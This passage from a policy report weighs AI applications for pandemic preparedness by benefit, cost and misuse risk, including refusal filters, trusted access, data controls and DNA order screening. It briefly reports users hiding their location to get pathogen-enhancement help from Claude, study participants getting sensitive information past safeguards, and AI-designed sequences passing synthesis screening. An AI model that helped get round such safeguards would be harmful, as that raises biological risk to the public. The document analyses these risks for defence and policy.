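The ten-year figures assume the yearly risk stays constant. Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, yet testing published with the forecasts suggested that one model already had.

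These forecasts are informed guesses about an event with very few precedents, and forecasters have overestimated AI's practical help before. In the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27 percent of the group with AI to finish the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of the group without it. Even if the absolute numbers are too high, these forecasts suggest that safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

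In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The disclosure does not show whether any of these attempts could have succeeded, or how many others went unnoticed. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) discusses the cases and argues that defending against such threats mostly requires the same abilities as defending against natural pandemics.

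### Misuse, application by application

How much an application would help an attacker depends largely on whether its output is useful to someone who isn't running a health system, and whether it needs data that only defenders hold, such as patient records. An application that works whatever the pathogen's origin also protects against the attacks that AI might make more likely.

| Application | Useful without a health system? | Needs defenders' own data? | Works whatever the origin? | Biological misuse | Main other misuse |
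|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching public reports for outbreaks | Hardly | No | Yes | Very low | Finding and punishing people who speak out |
| Detecting outbreaks in clinic records | No | Yes | Yes | Very low | Exposing patients |
| Sorting genetic fragments from samples | Hardly | Partly | Yes, if the sequencing is untargeted | Low | Tracking communities or travelers |
| Triage | No | Yes | Yes, after local testing | Very low | Denying care to some groups |
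| Running clinical trials | No | Yes | Yes | Very low | Exposing patients |
| Forecasting cases and sending supplies | Hardly | Mostly | Yes | Very low | Favoring some districts over others |
| Finding new uses for approved drugs | Hardly | No | Yes | Low | Promoting unproven drugs |
| Answering detailed laboratory questions | Yes | No | Yes | Moderate | Little |
| Designing vaccines and antibodies | Partly | Often not | Yes | Moderate to high | Little |
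| Predicting how viruses escape immunity | Yes | Often not | Yes | High | Little |

The ratings are judgments, and the two lowest rows are the most debatable. A tool that could design only antibodies would deserve a much lower rating, because antibodies are protective. But the tools that design antibodies and vaccine antigens are usually built on general protein models, which can serve other purposes. A model that predicts immune escape is harder to separate from misuse, because vaccine makers and attackers would want the same output.

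Even a perfect triage score with published code would add almost nothing to the biological danger, because an attacker has no patients to triage and no hospital to act on the result.

Some projects, such as CEPI's planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine, span several rows. CEPI could open the Engine's tools for trials and regulatory filings widely while restricting its design tools to vetted scientists. A single set of access rules for the whole Engine would either expose the riskiest functions or withhold the safest ones.

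Sequencing has the same problem to a lesser degree. A health agency gains from publishing what it has found, but a detailed list of what its network cannot detect would be more useful to an attacker than to the public. Agencies can instead share that list with laboratories and funders who could fill the gaps.

### Monitoring people and persuading them

Governments are more likely than terrorists to misuse the applications with the lowest biological risk. Buterin points out that citizens used to be protected because officials could not watch everybody. AI that reads and interprets records at scale removes much of that protection. Software that scans social media for unexplained deaths could also list the people who posted about them. In a country that punishes doctors for speaking out, this would endanger the people on whom early warning depends.

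Data collected for an epidemic can also be used for other purposes later. Singapore's government had assured people that data from its COVID-19 tracing program would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, it disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then limited this to serious crimes. This case involved no AI, and a court can approve such access for good reasons. But people who expect police access may refuse to take part next time, and contact tracing doesn't work without their participation.

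Persuasion is another risk that requires no laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-written content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people. A health ministry could use AI to explain a vaccine in dozens of languages and answer individual worries, but an attacker could use it to produce thousands of versions of a rumor that doctors are spreading the disease.

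The barrier that slowed beginners in the laboratory trial does not protect against disinformation, because the text is the finished product. The rumors about the Ebola trials and the arson attack on a treatment center in the Democratic Republic of the Congo happened without any known help from AI. Large numbers of convincing falsehoods in local languages could make such attacks more frequent. Health agencies can prepare by agreeing which doctors, religious leaders and radio stations will answer rumors, since people may distrust a ministry's chatbot as much as the ministry itself.

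### What refusals cost

Developers of language models can train them to refuse some requests. On sensitive subjects, OpenAI's models give the general public high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and detailed help with laboratory problems. Separate monitoring software blocks suspicious answers, and human reviewers can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, inform the police.

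Refusals do not stop everyone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time. Refusals also do little where people can run a model on their own computers. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5 percent of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

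Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones. Suppose a filter screens a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. If it blocks 95 percent of the dangerous questions and 1 percent of the others, it stops 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That may be acceptable if most of the 10,000 people lose only a few minutes. In an outbreak, though, some of them could be laboratory staff trying to work out why a test fails on patients who are clearly ill. Their questions may closely resemble an attacker's, because both concern a dangerous virus and a procedure that does not work.

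Developers can reduce this burden by narrowing what they block. None of the applications that the table rates very low requires detailed laboratory help with a pathogen. A filter triggered by every mention of Ebola would therefore hamper people who translate consent forms, summarize case reports or plan deliveries, with almost no gain in safety.

### Trusted access

Trusted access gives vetted users a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model, for developers of early detection, screening and other defenses. The program is open to qualified applicants from any country. A separate arrangement covers selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefense missions. These partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and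 OpenAI is also extending access to CEPI.

A large institution can pass vetting more easily than a small one because it has a legal department, a known address and colleagues who can vouch for it. A provincial laboratory in Ituri has fewer of these and may need the help more. It is also unclear whether the Congolese health ministry would count as an allied partner. Cherian and Hebbeler argue in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* that scientists in Korea, Rwanda and the United States should all be able to use such tools responsibly. Both work on biosecurity at CEPI, which would gain from wider access but suffer if somebody misused a tool it had supported.

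Vetting can also delay the response to an outbreak. If a laboratory applies after the outbreak begins and vetting takes ten days, infections that double every five days will have quadrupled before the laboratory gets access. Developers and health ministries could avoid this delay by vetting national and regional laboratories now, much as the organizers of the PARTNERS trial obtained ethical approval years before they needed it. Vetted users would still need monitoring because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an insider can get around identity checks.

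OpenAI calls its program defensive acceleration, but Buterin's version of the idea gives gatekeepers less control. Buterin argues that central authorities can themselves be dangerous, and wants open instructions that any modern medical facility could use to make a vaccine. The disagreement matters most for design tools. If a tool could help someone cause a pandemic, publishing it cannot be undone, whereas a company or government can loosen a restriction that turns out to be too strict. This argument for restricting access is weak for supply or triage software, and openness lets poorer countries inspect and adapt the tools.

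### Restricting data and screening DNA orders

Governments could also restrict the most sensitive data used to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control, with nearly all biological data at the lowest level, which has no restrictions. Controls on newly created data would tighten as the data became more likely to give a model dangerous abilities. At the strictest levels, approved scientists would run their programs inside a secure computing system and take out only checked results, as researchers already do with some health records.

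The scheme assumes that a model needs sensitive data to acquire sensitive abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral properties from ordinary sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if this turned out to be generally true. Leaving data out of training is also not enough by itself, because other researchers have partly restored a missing ability afterwards.

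The restrictions would give scientists more paperwork, raise their computing costs and slow collaboration. To limit the harm in an emergency, Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would help vaccine developers when speed matters most. But copies of the data would remain in circulation after the outbreak ended, and officials would have to decide quickly what counts as significant. They could speed up that decision by naming in advance who makes it and within how many hours.

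DNA synthesis companies provide a later checkpoint. An attacker with a digital design still has to make it physically, and many companies check orders against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. Researchers have found that some AI-designed sequences can pass this screening, so companies need to keep improving it and governments should not rely on it alone.

Screening is probably the least burdensome of these safeguards for defenders. It does not affect anyone who forecasts cases, sorts patients or runs a trial. It may delay vaccine and test developers, who have good reasons to order pieces of pathogens, while a company checks them. Companies could approve these customers before an outbreak and give their orders priority during one. To work, a screening rule has to cover nearly every supplier, because a refused customer can try another.

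## How should the candidates be ranked?

Published priority lists for AI in biodefense mostly put early warning near the top and have little on triage, clinical trials or supply. They include no estimates of how many days or lives each use would save, but a rough calculation can provide them. In an example modeled on the start of the 2026 Ebola epidemic, a tool that gives an earlier signal saves no lives until the local laboratory can identify the virus. Once the laboratory can do so, the tool becomes one of the best things to buy.

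### Four lists and the people behind them

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update from a US panel founded in 2014, calls for investment in six areas:

- surveillance and forecasting
- diagnostics, countermeasure discovery and response planning
- tools for working out where a pathogen came from
- marks that make AI-designed sequences traceable
- testing of AI models before release
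- screening of DNA orders

The panel wrote it after a public meeting on 4 June and added AI as the sixteenth priority in an existing program. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021) interviewed 66 experts and held four roundtables to choose the original fifteen. Its staff used no quantitative methods.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) came out on the day of the June meeting. It sets out five actions: giving vetted institutions access to OpenAI's models, speeding up medical countermeasures, building early warning, strengthening diagnostics and response, and measuring the results. It does not explain how OpenAI chose them.

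*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND, a US research organization, ran with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus started a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build.

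The last list covers the whole response and is not about AI. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues sort measures into high, medium and low priority in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, the opening chapter of the pandemic volume of the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities*. They relied on expert opinion about impact, feasibility and cost, and call the result tentative because there is little evidence from poorer countries.

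All four lists include early warning, but they are not four independent endorsements of it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites OpenAI's plan in its notes, and RAND's participants were deciding what the US government would need in one scenario, not comparing uses of AI.

The Commission's six areas do not include patient triage, clinical trials or supply. OpenAI mentions "resource allocation" once, in a list of nine tasks, and does not mention clinical trials. Sharma and colleagues include all three, calling for a trial network with volunteers who have consented in advance, a stronger oxygen supply chain, and health centers that provide triage and oxygen. Specialists do study AI for triage (for example, Franc, Verde and colleagues, 2025, *Applications of artificial intelligence-guided clinical decision support in disaster medicine*), but that work has had little influence on the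 main AI lists.

People tend to give priority to the work they know. About 30 people from US public health laboratories met in April 2023 and made 19 recommendations, many about the role of laboratories and their staff (*Strengthening the US Public Health Lab System*). Experts advising the US military's health system put coordination, telehealth and supply chains among their 25 highest-rated recommendations (*Beyond the After-Action Review* (2026)).

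The sources' financial interests and viewpoints matter too. OpenAI sells models, and its first action is to extend access to them. The exercises in RAND's series simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers, which helps explain their attention to intelligence and weapons monitoring. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends AI surveillance, air and wastewater monitoring, and vaccine factories, but it also aims to preserve the American lead in AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's undated *Sponsors / Donors* page lists the vaccine maker Bavarian Nordic as a current donor and the countermeasure companies Emergent and SIGA as past ones. The commission's list includes countermeasures but not hospital triage, though the donations do not show that donors shaped it.

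*Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* describes a more transparent method. Eighty experts proposed 163 research ideas, and the organizers had them scored against criteria fixed in advance. Stronger health systems and faster production of vaccines and treatments were among the top priorities. Readers can see why one idea ranked above another, but the scores are opinions, not estimates of days saved or deaths prevented.

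### A procedure in six steps

A health ministry or funder could instead start from the delays that actually occurred:

1. **List the delays.** For each one, write down the date it began, the date it ended and the step that was waiting for it.
2. **Find the bottleneck.** For each delay, ask whether the next step would have started sooner if this one had taken no time at all. If not, speeding it up saves nothing for now.
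3. **Estimate the gain.** Work out how many days the tool would save at the bottleneck, and convert them into deaths averted using the doubling time. Some tools, such as those for supply, avert deaths without saving days, so their gain needs a separate estimate.
4. **Discount it.** Multiply by the chance that the benefit is real, based on the evidence grade, and then by the chance that the tool will work in an emergency, with power cuts, missing staff and late data.
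5. **Subtract misuse.** Estimate the deaths that the tool might cause by helping an attacker.
6. **Divide by the cost.** Include data, staff and laboratories as well as software.

In symbols, the score is

(B × g × w − M) / C,

where B is the number of deaths averted if everything works, g the chance that the benefit is real, w the chance that the tool works in an emergency, M the expected deaths from misuse, and C the cost in millions of dollars.

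The discounts are judgments. A ministry might set g at 0.9 for measured benefit in real use, 0.6 for a prospective trial, 0.3 for a test on past data and 0.1 for a proposal. Even 0.3 may be too high in some fields, since few of the COVID-19 prediction models were sound.

### An example with four candidates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an Ebola-like virus appears in a remote province, and 1,000 people would die under the usual response. The first patient falls ill on day 0, an alert reaches the authorities on day 11, and the response starts when a laboratory identifies the virus on day 21. The provincial laboratory's standard test can't detect this virus, so its first results are negative, and samples go to the capital only after more people have died. Infections double every ten days, and the final death toll is proportional to the number of people infected when the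 response starts.

The ministry is considering four tools. Software that searches reports and clinic notes would raise the alert five days earlier. A sequencer in the provincial laboratory, with software to sort the genetic fragments, would identify the virus three days after the alert. A supply tool would send treatments to the districts that need them most and avert 60 deaths. An AI-designed vaccine would arrive late in the epidemic and avert 200 deaths.

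The two tools for the early days depend on each other:

| Tools in place | Alert | Virus identified | Days saved | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Day 11 | Day 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier signal only | Day 6 | Day 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Local sequencing only | Day 11 | Day 14 | 7 | 380 |
| Both | Day 6 | Day 9 | 12 | 560 |

An earlier signal alone does not start the response sooner, because the standard test still misses the virus, as it did in Ituri. If the laboratory can also identify the virus, getting the signal five days earlier averts 180 deaths.

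These are the scores after discounts, misuse and cost:

| Candidate | Deaths averted if it works (B) | Evidence (g) | Works in an emergency (w) | Misuse deaths (M) | Cost, $ million (C) | Net deaths averted | Net deaths averted per $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply allocation | 60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Local sequencing | 380 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 56 | 14 |
| Vaccine design | 200 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
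| Earlier signal, with the old test | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier signal, once sequencing works | 180 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 38 | 38 |

A ministry should rank the four tools again after each purchase, because the signal tool moves from last place to first once the sequencer is working. A ministry that ranked them only once would buy the supply tool first and the sequencer next, and would reject the signal tool.

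The order of purchase also matters. If the ministry bought the sequencer and the signal tool on the same day, the signal tool would avert deaths only if both worked. The sequencer has a 15 percent chance of delivering its benefit (0.3 × 0.5), so the signal tool's 38 deaths averted would fall to about 6. It makes sense to find out whether the sequencer works before paying for a tool that depends on it.

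The ministry should also score options that involve no AI. Suppose it spends $0.5 million on a courier contract and a rule that samples from any deadly cluster go straight to the capital if the first test is negative. If that identifies the virus on day 16, it saves five days and averts 290 deaths. Even if this estimate is discounted as heavily as the sequencer's, the contract averts 87 deaths per million dollars, more than twice the best score in the table. The sequencer would then save only two more days, and its score would drop from 14 to 3.

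### Changing one assumption

The example covers one country, but a pandemic affects many. Suppose the same virus reaches 20 countries and would kill 1,000 people in each. Every country has to pay for its own sequencers, staff and stock records, so the scores of the tools that depend on them stay about the same. A vaccine has to be designed only once. For the same $10 million, it now averts 600 deaths after discounts, or 590 after subtracting deaths from misuse, so its score rises from 2 to 59. It overtakes the supply tool once the virus has reached 12 countries.

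That $10 million covers only the design work, assuming the trials and factories would be needed with or without AI. The example also assumes that all 20 countries get the vaccine in time, which did not happen with COVID-19. If only five got it in time, the vaccine's score would be 14, well below the supply tool's 32.

The result also depends on the misuse estimate, the least certain number in the table. For scale, the biosecurity specialists' forecasts described earlier imply that AI with expert-level virology skills would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and at least 100 with them. A vaccine design tool would account for only part of that risk.

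If misuse of the vaccine tool were expected to cause 100 deaths, its score in the 20-country case would be 50, still the highest of the four. If misuse were expected to cause 1,200 deaths, the score would be minus 60, and the ministry would do better not to use the tool. The other three tools' scores would hardly change, because their misuse risk is close to zero. How developers control access therefore matters far more for vaccine design than for the other tools.

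### Objections to ranking this way

In modeling cited by Sharma and colleagues, pandemic influenza causes roughly twice the expected yearly losses of new coronaviruses, and far more than Ebola and its relatives. The same modeling puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20 percent over ten years. But many plans start from COVID-19. For example, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a stress test of US disease monitoring.

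Planning for the wrong disease has done harm before. In 2020, many governments followed influenza plans that stressed hand washing, clean surfaces and school closures, and often didn't issue guidance on ventilation until months later.

A ministry can reduce this problem by running the procedure on several different outbreaks. Suppose standard tests detect the next virus, as they usually do with influenza. The sequencer then saves no days, while a signal five days earlier averts 290 of 1,000 deaths, and the signal tool scores 61 after discounts. If the ministry thinks a detectable virus and an undetectable one are equally likely, the signal tool scores about 30, the sequencer 7 and the supply tool 32. The supply and signal tools are nearly tied, but a ministry that had studied only Ebola would have ranked the signal tool last.

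**The benefits of saving days do not simply add together.** If four developers each show that their tool would cut deaths by 30 percent, the combined cut isn't 120 percent but, at best, 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴), when the effects are independent. In the Ebola-like example, saving five days cuts the outbreak by 29 percent no matter when those days are saved. That prevents 290 deaths from a toll of 1,000, but only 180 if the sequencer has already reduced the toll to 620.

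Two tools can also avert more deaths together than the sum of what they avert separately. The signal tool alone averts no deaths and the sequencer alone averts 380, but together they avert 560. Scoring each tool separately would leave out this gain, so the ministry should also score sensible combinations.

**The scores contain hidden value judgments.** Counting deaths gives an 80-year-old and a child equal weight. Influenza pandemics typically hit younger people harder than COVID-19 did, so counting years of life instead could change the ranking. A US agency may count only American lives, which would change the value of a sequencer in Ituri. The score also subtracts the average harm from misuse, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a certain thousand, though many people would consider the first much worse.

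A government could restrict any tool above a certain risk of catastrophic misuse to vetted users, however high its score, instead of subtracting that risk from the score. For the other judgments, a ministry could gather estimates through the Delphi method. *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* explains that experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what others think. Anonymity keeps senior or forceful people from dominating. The ministry could then publish the range of answers for each input and show which inputs change the ranking. This would let outsiders check the judgments, which they can't do when a committee ranks by discussion.

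### Buying a portfolio

Nobody knows which virus will come next, so a ministry should not put all its money into whichever tool scores highest today. A sensible mix might include a cheap tool with proven everyday benefits, whatever fixes the current bottleneck, and a few small trials of tools that would score well if they worked. In the example, a prospective trial that raised the evidence for the signal tool from 0.3 to 0.6 would double its score. A trial that did the same for the vaccine tool would raise its score in a single country only from 2 to 5, so the signal trial should come first.

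Some money should go to defenses that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI will strengthen attackers faster than defenders because physical defenses can't be scaled up as fast as software. The 2021 biodefense program recommended air filtration, better airflow and self-sterilizing surfaces, which keep working when detection fails. OpenAI suggests using AI to help develop clean-air technology and better respirators, though someone still has to make and install them.

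The type of funding can distort the mix of projects. On 24 October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public money and company commitments for a new UK laboratory. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is providing £100 million and the two companies up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash. Credits make AI cheaper to use, but they can't pay for reagents, couriers or nurses. If officials count credits as part of the budget, projects that mostly need computing will look like better value than they are.

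### Daily use in ordinary times

A tool that staff use every day has a better chance of working in an emergency, because staff know its faults, the data are already coming in, and somebody notices when a server fails. Sierra Leone's medicine tool is worth its cost in ordinary years, so an epidemic version would only have to be worth the extra cost of adding a forecast and retraining staff. If that extra cost were $0.2 million instead of $1 million, the supply tool's score in the example would rise from 32 to 162.

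Sharma and colleagues make the same case for laboratories, surveillance systems and health workers, which improve routine care and can expand in an outbreak. But some facilities don't have enough routine work to keep running between emergencies. Regional vaccine factories, for example, could make seasonal influenza vaccine, but many poor countries have little demand for it.

Success in routine use still doesn't prove that a model will work in an emergency. A model that predicts demand for malaria medicine well may fail when a new disease keeps patients away from clinics. Daily use raises w in the formula, but only a test under emergency conditions can show by how much.

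### Rehearsal

Many exercises test leaders rather than tools. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a February 2025 exercise in which the US nonprofit and the Munich Security Conference took senior leaders through a fictional pandemic that began with the misuse of AI and biology. Such an exercise can show who has authority, but not whether a laboratory can identify a virus.

OpenAI proposes trying AI tools in preparedness exercises, with expert review and clear measures of whether readiness improves. For the provincial sequencer, organizers could send the laboratory a harmless coded sample that its standard test is known to miss, cut the internet connection halfway through, and record the hours until the right answer reached the ministry. For the signal tool, they could replay an old outbreak's reports in the order they arrived, mixed with reports from years without an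 outbreak, and count the false alarms and the days gained.

The results can change the ranking. If a drill raises the sequencer's chance of working in an emergency from 0.5 to 0.9, the sequencer's score rises from 14 to 25. If the drill fails because the laboratory has no reagents, the ministry learns this in an afternoon and can postpone the signal tool until it has fixed the problem.

The organizers should choose a scenario that the tool's developers haven't seen and vary it from one exercise to the next. RAND's participants faced an AI-generated virus and asked for intelligence gathering and better surveillance. In a drill about a bad influenza season, they might have asked for nurses and oxygen.

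### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

A warning tool saves no time if officials spend two weeks deciding whether to believe it. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Sharma and colleagues explain that leaders hesitate without them because early action that works prevents the threat from materializing, and so looks like an overreaction. They recommend triggers that are simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance, and want emergency money to flow automatically when an outbreak crosses the threshold.

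For the Ebola-like example, a trigger could be two unexplained deaths among health workers in one district within two weeks. If that happened, money would be released for an investigation and samples would be sent for sequencing, whatever the standard test showed. Some of these investigations will find malaria or a poisoning instead. If ten investigations a year are unnecessary and each costs $20,000, the ministry can weigh that $200,000 against the days it expects to gain.

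Like the PARTNERS protocol, other agreements can be ready before an outbreak. They can specify which records the software may read, who may see patients' names, which laboratories already have vetted access to restricted models, and who can switch a tool off if it goes wrong. Signing them costs little compared with buying a sequencer, and without them even the top-ranked tool may sit unused while lawyers and officials negotiate.
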